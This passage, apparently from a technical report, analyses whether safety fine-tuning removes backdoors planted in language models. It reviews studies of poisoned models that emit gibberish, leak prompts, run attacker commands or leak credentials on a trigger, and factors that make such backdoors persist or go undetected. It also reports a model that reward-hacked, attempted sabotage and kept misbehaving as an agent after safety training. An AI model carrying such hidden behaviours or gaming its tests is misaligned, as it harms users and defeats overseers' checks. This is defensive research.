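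Each training step subtracts η·∂L/∂w from a weight w, where L is the loss and the learning rate η sets the size of the steps. For a single example, ∂L/∂w is how much the loss would change if the output changed, multiplied by how much the output would change if w changed. This product is zero if the output already has the lowest possible loss or if w has no influence on the output for that example.

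### A model with two weights

Suppose a model computes the output a + b·t, where t is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The correct output is always 0, and the loss is half the squared error, L = ½(a + b·t)². The weight b is the backdoor, and it starts at b_0. The gradients are

∂L/∂a = a + b·t

∂L/∂b = t·(a + b·t)

If the safety data never contain the trigger, then t = 0 in every example and ∂L/∂b = 0 at every step. Training brings a to 0 from any starting value but leaves b at b_0, no matter how many such examples are added.

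Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all the trained weights slightly at each step. The decoupled form applies this shrinkage separately from the gradient, multiplying each weight by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the decay setting. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.01, b loses one millionth of its value per step. It would lose about 0.1 per cent over 1,000 steps and half its value over about 693,000. Over the 7,364 steps of Gaperon's instruction tuning, it would lose about 0.7 per cent at these settings.

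Real triggers are rarely so separate from ordinary inputs. The features inside a model that respond to a trigger phrase may also respond weakly to other text. To represent a faint overlap, let t = 0.1 on ordinary inputs and keep t = 1 on triggered ones, with a starting at 0. The backdoor now causes a small error of 0.1·b_0 on ordinary inputs, and training corrects it. But ∂L/∂b is only a tenth of ∂L/∂a, so whenever a falls by some amount s, b falls by 0.1·s. Training stops when the ordinary output is back at its target:

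−s + 0.1·(b_0 − 0.1·s) = 0, so s = 0.1·b_0/1.01 ≈ 0.099·b_0

This leaves b at 99 per cent of b_0. The output on a triggered input is a + b = −0.099·b_0 + 0.990·b_0, or about 89 per cent of its original value. Most of the correction was to a, which lowered all outputs a little and left the backdoor nearly intact.

If every ordinary input has an overlap of size t, the same calculation leaves b at 1/(1 + t²) of its starting value and the triggered output at (1 − t)/(1 + t²).

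| Overlap t on ordinary inputs | b after training | Output on triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 0% |

These figures depend on the set-up. Language-model developers usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps by the typical size of its gradient, so a and b would move equally far. An overlap of 0.1 would then leave b at 91 per cent and the triggered output at 82 per cent. Training also changes the weights more if the base model has ordinary errors to correct. If a starts at b_0 instead of 0, plain gradient descent leaves b at 89 per cent and the triggered output at 80 per cent of b_0. The backdoor is weaker in both cases but far from gone.

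In all these cases a could absorb the correction because every ordinary input had the same overlap. If the overlap varies, no single value of a is right for all the inputs. Suppose t = 0 for half of the ordinary inputs and t = 0.1 for the rest. The outputs are right for both groups only when a = 0 and b = 0, so training eventually removes the backdoor, but slowly. At a learning rate of 0.1, an error in a halves about every 7 steps, while b halves about every 2,800. A short fine-tuning run could therefore correct nearly all the ordinary errors and leave most of b in place.

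### Dormant neurons

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found something close to the t = 0 case in real networks for face and speech recognition. Triggered inputs activated neurons that were dormant (output zero or close to zero) on clean inputs. These networks used the ReLU function, which outputs max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of the neuron's inputs. If z is negative for an example, the output stays at 0 after a small change in the incoming weights. The outgoing weights multiply that 0, so changing them has no effect either. That example therefore gives all the neuron's weights a gradient of zero.

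The experiments only partly support this explanation. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on clean data, the backdoor in a traffic-sign network still had an attack success rate of 92 per cent, as expected if its neurons were dormant, but the rate in a face-recognition network fell from 100 per cent to zero. They also made versions of the backdoors that shared neurons with clean inputs, which fine-tuning should have removed more easily. In the traffic-sign network it did, reducing the success rate to 42 per cent, but in a speech network the shared version kept a rate of 52 per cent, compared with 44 per cent for the original. Dormancy is probably one of several causes of survival. Most language models also use smoother activation functions than ReLU, so the gradients for dormant neurons would be small instead of exactly zero.

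*BAN* (2024) gives the same explanation for image classifiers, that fine-tuning on clean data fails to remove a backdoor because clean data don't activate it. It proposes adding noise to the neurons during fine-tuning. The noise can produce the backdoor's output without the trigger, which gives the backdoor's weights a gradient.

Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because the scores cover only what the model does during training. *BACKDOORL* (2021) fine-tuned game-playing agents that had learned to lose when they encountered a particular trigger action. Their winning rate against the trigger rose somewhat and then levelled off, changing by no more than about 1 per cent over another 500 epochs. The suggested reason, that the trigger action seldom occurs in normal play, is a conjecture, but it fits the two-weight model well.

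### When ordinary training does erode a backdoor

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, proved that fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the loss is strongly convex. This means that the loss curves upwards by at least a minimum amount σ > 0 in every direction, or that for any two settings x and y of the weights,

(∇L(x) − ∇L(y))·(x − y) ≥ σ‖x − y‖²

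where ∇L is the gradient, the list of derivatives for all the weights. Such a loss has a single lowest point. The number of steps needed to get within a distance ε of it is proportional to 1/ε, and a larger share of poisoned training data also increases the number.

The theorem relies heavily on the convexity assumption. In the two-weight model with t = 0, two settings that differ only in b have the same gradient, so the left side is zero and the assumption fails. It also fails when every ordinary input has an overlap of 0.1, because every point on the line a + 0.1·b = 0 has the lowest possible loss. In the mixed case the assumption holds, but σ is only about 0.0025, so b falls slowly. By the theorem, backdoors fade when the clean data determine every weight, which safety data are very unlikely to do for a model with billions of weights.

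Deep networks don't have convex losses, so Li and colleagues also tested small image classifiers. They trained networks with backdoors and then updated them 15 times on clean images, which they rotated or recoloured a little more each time. The backdoors gradually weakened, and they weakened faster when the images changed more between updates or the learning rate was higher. Raising the learning rate to 0.5 brought every backdoor below a 50 per cent success rate at the first update, but cut ordinary accuracy on one dataset from 92 to 60 per cent. A schedule that rose to 0.5 and then returned to zero had nearly the same effect on the backdoors and kept accuracy at 91 per cent. However, a regulator would be unlikely to accept this measure of success, because it counts a backdoor that works 40 per cent of the time as gone.

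They also found that backdoors from the initial training usually lasted longer than backdoors added during a later update, perhaps because full training spreads them more widely through the network. As the share of poisoned data rose, survival first increased and then fell to zero, whereas the theorem predicts a steady increase. The convex theory therefore does not reliably predict how long a backdoor will last in a deep network.

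A common description of the failures is that fine-tuning gets stuck. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) compared the weights of 512 neurons in an image classifier before and after fine-tuning. According to *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, the size of the weights barely changed, and the proposed explanation was that training could not leave a local minimum. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) tracked the loss on clean and triggered inputs separately. Plain fine-tuning, which minimises only the clean loss, had difficulty leaving a region where the backdoor still worked. Pushing the weights further from their starting values weakened the backdoors without harming clean performance.

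The two-weight model suggests there may be no loss barrier to cross. When every ordinary input has the same overlap, the loss is lowest along a whole line, and b can take any value on it. Gradient descent stops at the first point it reaches on that line, which is close to where it started. That would also explain why moving the weights further reduced clean performance so little.

Some evidence suggests that training also erodes hidden behaviours in language models when the two overlap. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments by Cao and colleagues on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. When the trigger was short, the model's middle layers still represented the input mainly as the harmful request it contained, so renewed safety training on ordinary harmful requests overwrote the backdoor. After one round,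 the backdoor was nearly useless. Backdoors with longer triggers kept a high success rate through several rounds.

Overlap can also make removal harder if the developer trains only part of the network. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) looked at the features that image classifiers compute just before their last layer. With 10 per cent of the training data poisoned, images with the trigger had clearly different features from clean images, and retraining the last layer removed the backdoor. At 1 per cent, the features overlapped and retraining the last layer no longer worked, probably because the layer received similar features for both groups and so couldn't treat them differently. Tuning that shifted the features was more effective.

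### A network that gradient descent cannot change

In the cases so far, different data or a higher learning rate might have removed the backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that gradient descent cannot change some networks, whatever the data, loss or learning rate. By their persistence theorem, every network N with d layers has a counterpart N′ with d + 1 layers that gives the same output on every input, is larger by at most a constant factor, and has zero gradient for every loss. Training therefore leaves the weights of N′ unchanged, however many steps are run.

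The proof uses a simple form of error correction. N′ contains three copies of N, and a final node outputs whatever the majority of them output. The copies start out in agreement, so if changing one weight alters one copy's output, the other two still form a majority and the output of N′ stays the same. The final node adds the three outputs, each 0 or 1, and checks whether the total is at least 3/2. The total is always 0 or 3 before any change, so moving the threshold anywhere between 0 and 3 makes no difference. Small changes to the final node's other weights also make no difference. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is therefore zero, so the gradient is zero.

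This is a counterexample to the claim that safety fine-tuning makes every possible base model safe. If N lacks the safety property Q, so does N′, and running any F based on gradient descent leaves N′ unchanged. The developer could in principle produce a valid proof of the run, because every gradient is in fact zero.

Such a model would be easy to notice. Its loss would never fall, and it would not learn even ordinary refusals. If the certificate publishes hashes, the released weights would have the same hash as the starting weights, assuming plain gradient descent without weight decay. Anyone who inspected the network would find three identical copies and a gradient of zero everywhere.

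A network in which only the backdoor resists training would be more dangerous. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that their backdoors based on digital signatures usually have this property. Part of such a network checks whether the input contains a valid signature, which nobody can feasibly produce without the secret key. On all other inputs the check fails and, with suitable activation functions, the weights that perform it get no gradient, while the rest of the network can train normally. Goldwasser and colleagues note that inspecting the model may still reveal the backdoor, and they leave open how far backdoors that are undetectable even from the weights can also be made to persist. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) builds a backdoor of this undetectable kind but did not test whether it persists.

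The proof also covers only networks whose units output either 0 or 1, a narrower scope than the phrase "every neural network" suggests. The derivative of such a unit is already zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not train even a single copy. With three copies, even a sizeable change to a single weight leaves the output the same. The majority argument doesn't carry over directly to language models, because they produce smoothly varying probabilities.

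The theorem does not cover methods that change many weights at once. Random noise, pruning (deleting neurons) and re-initialisation (replacing trained weights with random ones) can each damage two of the three copies together, and then the majority can be wrong. Liu and colleagues argue that enough noise must erase any backdoor, since it amounts to starting again from random weights. That much noise would also erase everything useful in the base model. How much noise it would take to erase a given backdoor is an open question.

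Checking the network's structure can rule out some persistent backdoors. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) fine-tuned backdoored classifiers of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. One backdoor in the weights faded slowly and another disappeared after one epoch, but a backdoor built into the architecture stayed. A verifier who knows that the declared procedure uses a standard architecture can rule out both this kind of backdoor and the three-copy network. The persistence theorem doesn't establish whether weights in a standard language-model architecture could be equally resistant.

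### Frozen base weights under LoRA

A backdoor in frozen base weights can still lose its effect under LoRA, because the adapter adds to what those weights compute.

In the two-weight model, a and b stay frozen and the adapter adds its own weights α and β, which start at 0. The output is (a + α) + (b + β)·t. The gradient for β is the same as the earlier gradient for b, so if t = 0 throughout training, β stays at 0 and the backdoor keeps its full effect. If t = 0.1 on ordinary inputs, plain gradient descent again leaves the triggered output at 89 per cent. Freezing b does not change the result in this simple case.

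In full fine-tuning, weight decay slowly shrinks b, whereas in LoRA it shrinks the adapter, which pulls the model back towards the base model. If an adapter had learned to cancel a backdoor, weight decay would slowly undo the cancellation unless further training examples kept it in place.

The same reasoning applies to a real layer, which computes Wx + BAx for an input vector x. Let G be the gradient that W would get if it were trainable. The gradient for B is GAᵀ and the gradient for A is BᵀG, so both are zero whenever G is zero. *Safety Anchor* (2026) states this condition for rank-1 adapters, in a study of the reverse danger, that a user's fine-tuning removes a model's safety training. If a backdoor trigger's signal enters a layer along a single direction, a rank-1 adapter is enough to cancel the layer's response to it, so low rank isn't the main obstacle to removing a backdoor. But the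 training data must contain examples that push the adapter towards cancelling that response.

LoRA can also disturb a backdoor by accident. Suppose the trigger's signal enters a layer along a direction u at right angles to every input in the safety data. Full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent does not change the layer's response to u, because each update to W acts only along directions that occurred in training. In LoRA, A usually starts with random values, so Au is not zero. As B learns to change the response to ordinary inputs, it also changes the response to u. Early in training, and with only one ordinary direction, this side effect is roughly 1/√r the size of the intended change at rank r, or about a third at rank 8 and a quarter at rank 16. Its sign is random, so it is as likely to strengthen the backdoor as to weaken it.

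Adapters in other layers can interfere too. In Gaperon-8B, the trigger signal has to pass through most of the layers, so a change in any of them could disrupt it. Even if an adapter cancels a backdoor completely, it does so only while it is in use. A company that releases the base model and the adapter as separate files therefore also gives its users the original backdoored model.

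## Experiments on whether planted behaviours survive safety training

*Sleeper Agents* reported in 2024 that language models fine-tuned to misbehave when a trigger appears can keep that behaviour through ordinary safety training. Li and Fung add in their survey that such training can even teach a model to hide a backdoor better.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, object that the sleeper-agent researchers planted the behaviour after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. An attacker could copy this only with access to the model between pretraining and safety training, which they doubt is realistic. The objection is strong if the attacker is an outsider who can only publish text on the web, but much weaker if the attacker supplies open weights and can fine-tune the model in any way before publishing it. Whoever the attacker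 is, a model may store a behaviour differently if it learned it in a short burst at the end instead of gradually among billions of ordinary sentences, so behaviours planted in these two ways might not survive safety training equally well.

### Behaviours planted during pretraining

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test the stages in their real order. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens each, with poisoned text making up 0.1 per cent of the data. They then ran supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, both on data without poison. The safety examples came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers.

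They planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models:

- producing gibberish when the trigger appears
- repeating the whole prompt when the trigger appears, including any private text in it
- complying with harmful requests when the trigger appears
- favouring one product over a competitor, or asserting a false comparison such as that Europe is larger than Africa, with no trigger at all

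The first, second and fourth behaviours survived. After both stages of fine-tuning, the gibberish models still produced gibberish on up to 100 per cent of triggered prompts, and without the trigger their output was as good as a clean model's. The larger models with the second backdoor leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written extraction attack. The biases also persisted across the 50 product and 50 factual comparisons tested. But the models with the third backdoor were not consistently less safe than clean models.

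Zhang and colleagues count a behaviour as persistent if it has any measurable effect after fine-tuning, however small, compared with a model trained without the poisoned data. For the biases, they compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so the results don't show how often the model would write the biased answer itself. For the base models, they give a few sample outputs but no rates, because most of the behaviours are hard to measure in a model that cannot yet hold a conversation. Readers therefore can't calculate how much of each behaviour the fine-tuning removed.

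The gibberish backdoor worked about as well with 0.01 per cent of the data poisoned as with 0.1 per cent, and it was still clearly present at 0.001 per cent, or about a million tokens. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat this test for the other three behaviours.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and generally gave the larger ones more data, as developers do. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035 per cent of the tokens for a 600-million-weight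 model and only 0.00016 per cent for the largest. A developer therefore can't assume that a large enough dataset will dilute the poisoned documents until they have no effect.

These 72 models show how easily someone can plant a behaviour, but not whether it survives safety training, because Souly and colleagues did not put them through any. They say they have not assessed whether the behaviours persist through realistic post-training, and they call earlier findings on the question "inconclusive". *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* nevertheless lists their paper among those showing that poisoned behaviours survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO. That citation is not further evidence for Zhang and colleagues' result.

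*Agentic Backdoors* adds its own evidence from models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Poison again made up 0.1 per cent of the 100 billion pretraining tokens. Clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning then turned each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a script from an attacker's website. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a kind of file path that can occur in a user's own request.

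| Weights | Success after all stages, file-path trigger | Success after all stages, rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Once supervised fine-tuning had made the behaviour appear, the later stages hardly changed it. For the 4-billion-weight model with the file-path trigger, the success rate stayed between 91 and 93 per cent through DPO and reinforcement learning. DPO used the HH-RLHF safety preferences, so this is fairly direct evidence that a standard kind of safety training can leave a behaviour from pretraining intact.

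These rates count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts works. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8 per cent per attempt would produce the 92.7 per cent figure, and about 0.35 per cent would produce the 10.5 per cent figure. If some prompts are more vulnerable than others, the average rates per attempt are higher. The rule is reasonable for modelling an attacker who can keep trying, but it makes the rates hard to compare with those from studies that allow one attempt.

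The rates also vary a lot between training runs. One of the three runs behind the 10.5 per cent figure scored 20.0 per cent, so the other two must have averaged about 6 per cent. A single run at a much lower dose, 2,500 poisoned documents or 0.0005 per cent of the data, ended at 1.4 per cent. A run with twenty times as much poison ended at 0.8 per cent. The difference is probably noise, because more poison shouldn't lower the rate. These low-dose runs suggest that a weak backdoor can survive, but they don't reliably show how often.

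Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean model. On prompts without the trigger, the agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06 per cent of attempts.

### Training against the planted behaviour

Zhang and colleagues' third backdoor, compliance with harmful requests, matters most for refusals, and it was the only one that did not survive safety training. The two-weight model from the previous section suggests why. Safety training contains many harmful requests and penalises compliance with them. A triggered harmful request looks much like an ordinary one, so the overlap is large and the updates should weaken the backdoor. The gibberish backdoor gets little correction because nothing in the safety data looks like a request for gibberish.

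But these models may never have learned the behaviour properly. When the trigger appeared after safety training, it clearly still affected them, and they often produced incoherent text with hints of unsafe content. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer because they had received only 5 per cent of a full pretraining run. Without a success rate from before fine-tuning, it is impossible to tell whether the safety training removed the backdoor or there was little to remove.

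Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, measured a similar behaviour before and after preference training. They planted it during supervised fine-tuning in four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 refusals, and replacing 2 per cent of these (90 examples) with triggered compliance was enough to produce a success rate above 90 per cent. They then trained the models on clean HH-RLHF preferences with either DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning with a reward model. With either method, the success rate fell to nearly zero in all four models.

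This is the clearest case of ordinary safety training removing the effect of a backdoor. It also shows that planting a behaviour after pretraining, as in *Sleeper Agents*, doesn't guarantee that it will last.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the clean training "deactivated" the backdoor without eliminating it. They base this on experiments in which they poisoned the later stage too. Poisoning only the reward model's data or only the supervised data produced almost no harmful compliance after PPO. Poisoning both produced high success rates in the larger models but not in the smallest. The first backdoor therefore helped the later poisoning succeed.

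However, in those experiments the poisoned stage replaced the clean one. To show that clean training had only deactivated the backdoor, an experiment would have to run the clean stage first and then bring the behaviour back. One experiment with Llama-3 8B came close to this design by putting clean DPO between the poisoned supervised stage and the poisoned PPO stage, and PPO could not revive the backdoor. That result suggests the clean stage removed most of what the later poisoning relied on. Clean training may still only deactivate backdoors in other cases, but this evidence doesn't establish that.

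Their broader warning about stage-wise assurance is better supported. In the PPO experiments, a reviewer who tested the effect of each poisoned dataset separately would have found both harmless, but the two together produced an unsafe model.

In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues found that further training removed a planted behaviour equally well. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, to plant a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. Then, in a "simulated alignment" stage, they trained the model to answer German questions in English. With 2,000 examples and 250 training steps, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero, whether or not general instruction tuning came first. They also planted the behaviour in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and training on 100 of the same examples brought its success rate below 30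 per cent. They suggest that the service probably trains only a small set of added weights, which could make a behaviour easier to overwrite.

The examples in both cases directly penalised the planted output. This is close to what refusal training does when the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests. But a developer who did not know about a language-switching backdoor would have no reason to collect German questions with English answers. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that safety training can remove a behaviour that its examples happen to oppose.

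### Erosion by unrelated training

Clean training can also weaken a backdoor without directly targeting it. Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on ordinary text after the language-switching backdoor had reached a success rate of nearly 100 per cent, and the rate fell slowly. In one version, where they planted the backdoor near the end of pretraining, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in clean training removed about the same number of percentage points. Removing the last of such a backdoor this way would take a great deal of training.

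Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, phrases that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the behaviour. These false activations quickly stopped during clean training, while the real trigger kept working for much longer. A tester guessing at triggers would therefore have been more likely to find the backdoor before the clean training than after it.

Every version of the backdoor started with a success rate near 100 per cent, but how fast it faded depended on how the poisoned examples were distributed during training. Evidently, a high initial success rate doesn't determine how long a backdoor will last. In one comparison, the version that faded faster at first had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues had only three versions and decline to draw a general rule from them.

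In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on poisoned examples followed by up to 100,000 harmless instruction examples. The backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, was almost gone by the end, even though the later data contained no harmful requests for the model to refuse. This counts against any simple theory in which only closely related examples can erase a backdoor. The training may have erased it by changing the whole model a lot. In a separate check, 1,000 clean examples cut the model's accuracy on an easy science test from 95 to 50 per cent, partly because it no longer answered multiple-choice questions in the expected form. A commercial developer would probably not accept fine-tuning this destructive.

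Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied the case of a company that downloads a backdoored model and trains it into a software-engineering agent. The planted behaviour, sending a file of credentials to an attacker, succeeded 100 per cent of the time in the supplied models. The company trained for competence at the job, using 3,000 supervised updates on successful software repairs and then 150 steps of reinforcement learning. This training included no safety examples.

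| Weights | Supplied model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed most of the behaviour, and reinforcement learning left the remainder almost unchanged. Continuing the supervised training on the same data further reduced the rate in the 7-billion-weight model but didn't eliminate the backdoor. Each rate comes from 100 triggered inputs, so the true rate behind the 20 per cent figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 29 per cent. The changes during reinforcement learning are much too small to interpret. In a second test, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the rate for the 30-billion-weight model rose from 6 to 12 per cent, which could also easily be chance.

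A remaining 7 per cent is still serious for an agent that handles credentials. If each encounter with the trigger had an independent 7 per cent chance of causing a leak, ten encounters would cause at least one leak about half the time.

The largest model's 7 per cent rate may be weak evidence about backdoors in large models that still work properly. The original model solved 33.7 per cent of a set of real software problems, but the backdoored version solved only 6.7 per cent and never recovered during later training. A customer might well have rejected such a weak model without suspecting a backdoor.

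Zhan and colleagues also report that base models prepared to withstand later training kept far more of the behaviour. The 7-billion-weight version was still at 74 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 76 per cent after reinforcement learning.

### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

In these experiments, researchers chose the unwanted behaviour. An Anthropic study published in November 2025 started from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways they had not trained, including attempting sabotage.

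Safety training with chat-style prompts then made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when the model worked as an agent, using tools to carry out a task. The kind of task acted somewhat like a trigger, although nobody had designed it as one. A developer who used the same style of prompt for safety training and testing would have thought the training had completely succeeded.

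This behaviour arose during reinforcement learning, so it was not in the base model. But it was already in the weights when safety training began, as a planted backdoor would be. The study shows that a behaviour can survive safety training without an attacker, or even a secret phrase.

### Why the results differ

The studies differ in so many ways at once that no single factor explains their results.

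| Study | Model sizes | When the behaviour was planted | Planted behaviour | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Pretraining | Gibberish, prompt leaks, biases | Supervised, DPO | Measurable effect remained |
| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Pretraining | Harmful compliance | Supervised, DPO | No consistent effect |
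| *Agentic Backdoors* | 0.6 to 4 billion | Pretraining | Running a malicious command | Supervised, DPO, reinforcement learning | 2.1% to 92.7% within 32 attempts |
| Souly and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Resumed pretraining | Switching to German | Training against German answers | Almost zero |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 1.7 to 8 billion | Supervised fine-tuning | Harmful compliance | DPO or PPO | Almost zero |
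| Zhan and colleagues | 3 to 30 billion | Before the customer's fine-tuning | Leaking credentials | Supervised, reinforcement learning | 7% to 20% |

**Model size.** In *Agentic Backdoors*, survival rose with model size for both triggers, and Souly and colleagues describe the sleeper-agent backdoors as more persistent in larger models. Zhang and colleagues saw a clear size effect only for prompt leaks. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the middle-sized model kept the most, but the largest came from a different model family and had lost much of its ability. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested attacks on fine-tuning under common conditions and found that their effectiveness depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with size. On balance, larger models seem to keep more of the planted behaviour, but extending a trend from models with 0.6,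 1.7 and 4 billion weights to one hundreds of times larger would be a guess.

The kind of behaviour seems to explain survival better than size does. Harmful compliance disappeared in both studies that put it through safety training on HH-RLHF. Gibberish, prompt leaks and malicious commands survived training on the same dataset, which has little to do with any of them. Safety training does best against the behaviour it was designed to prevent, so a regulator has more reason to trust it for refusals than for a broader safety property that also covers leaks, sabotage or biased advice. Even so, it does not always remove what it targets. In *Sleeper Agents*, some backdoors persisted through training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

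**Amount of safety training.** Very few studies have varied the amount of safety training on its own. Souly and colleagues tried different numbers of alignment examples on GPT-3.5-turbo, and Zhan and colleagues tracked the success rate during supervised training, but neither used ordinary safety data. Zhang and colleagues, Sanderson and colleagues and *Agentic Backdoors* all relied on HH-RLHF for safety, so their results could share that dataset's gaps. A large developer's safety training is probably longer and more varied, which should help to the extent that the extra examples overlap with the hidden behaviour. If there is no overlap, the two-weight model predicts that more training will achieve little.

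Deliberate efforts to make a planted behaviour last had the largest effect of any factor. Zhan and colleagues compared ordinary and prepared versions of the same model under the same later training, and the results were 20 and 74 per cent respectively. *Agentic Backdoors* compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents, with the same trigger, command, dose and model size. The final success rate was 3.2 per cent for one and 92.7 per cent for the other. Testing only the first would have suggested that clean training makes the attack nearly harmless.

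A failed backdoor is therefore weak evidence about other backdoors. Sanderson and colleagues deliberately used a trigger phrase they had not optimised, which is sensible for studying how stages interact. Their near-zero rates are a reasonable guide to careless attackers, but a regulator can learn much less from them about an attacker who expects the model to go through safety training, as any competent attacker would.

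### What would make the results general

Experimenters would first need to measure the same behaviour in the same model before and after safety training. For behaviours that appear only in conversation, they could use harmless examples to teach a copy of the base model the chat format, then take the first measurement in that copy. This would distinguish a behaviour the model never learned from one that safety training removed, which was not possible in Zhang and colleagues' test of harmful compliance.

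Researchers would also need to change one factor at a time. Suppose they used two model sizes and two behaviours, with three pretraining runs of each combination, for a total of 12 pretraining runs. Giving copies of each base model three different amounts of safety training would then take 36 fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so it is surprising that few studies have varied it. At least one behaviour should conflict with the safety data, and at least one should not be covered by them.

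The hardest requirement is a fully trained model of realistic size. Few outsiders can afford to pretrain one, and no developer wants to put a dangerous backdoor into its main product. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers include harmless backdoors in their own large pretraining runs, at several doses, and test whether they still work at the end of the whole training pipeline. The Gaperon models already contain suitable triggers and had about 40 times as much pretraining as the models in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Testing how well those triggers work after different kinds of fine-tuning would be a cheap start. However, the triggers only switch the output language, so the results would provide little evidence about harmful compliance.

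Reports should give the success rate both per attempt and over many attempts, and experiments should use enough triggered inputs to make a low rate meaningful. If a backdoor fails on all 100 triggered inputs, its true success rate could still be 3 per cent. Someone who knew the trigger and tried it 100 times would then have about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

These experiments could measure how often safety training removes the behaviours that people have thought to plant. A regulator could use that figure for accidental behaviours and unsophisticated attacks, where the next case is likely to resemble earlier ones. For a base model from an untrusted supplier, the figure would overstate the chance of removal, because the supplier can run the same experiments and publish only a model whose backdoor survived them.

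## Finding or removing a hidden behaviour without a proof of its absence

Inspecting the base model's weights could supply the missing precondition P without a proof of pretraining if it ruled out every hidden behaviour that would survive the safety stage. But cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that no efficient inspection can rule out certain backdoors. Practical methods do find many backdoors that weren't designed to evade them. However, the most successful methods compare a fine-tuned model with a base model the auditor already trusts, so they help little when the base model itself may contain the backdoor.

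### Black-box and white-box undetectability

Goldwasser and colleagues, who proved the persistence theorem, also define what it means for a backdoor to be undetectable. An honest procedure, Train, produces a model h. A dishonest one, Backdoor, produces a model h̃ and a secret key, and anyone who has the key can turn an ordinary input into a triggered one by changing it slightly. The auditor runs a test A, which outputs 1 if the model looks suspicious. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test A satisfies

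|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

Here n is a security parameter, which roughly sets the length of the key. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The right-hand side shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other such power.

Suppose a fair coin toss decides which of the two models the auditor gets. A test with a difference of 0.02 would let the auditor guess correctly 51 per cent of the time. Against an undetectable backdoor, even that advantage disappears as n grows.

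The strength of the definition depends on what the auditor can see. For black-box undetectability, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read the outputs. For white-box undetectability, the auditor receives a complete description of the model, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version in which the auditor learns only averages over the data, such as the expected loss, much as a regulator would from a table of benchmark scores.

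No precondition that an auditor could efficiently check from the weights would screen out a white-box undetectable backdoor. If honestly pretrained models satisfy such a precondition 99.9 per cent of the time, models with the backdoor must also satisfy it 99.9 per cent of the time, give or take a negligible amount. Otherwise, checking the precondition would be an efficient way to detect the backdoor.

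Auditing the model after safety fine-tuning doesn't help. Running F on the base model and then examining the result is a longer efficient test, so the auditor still couldn't tell which of the two base models F had been run on. F might remove the backdoor, but the auditor couldn't confirm that it had.

### A backdoor that no search can find

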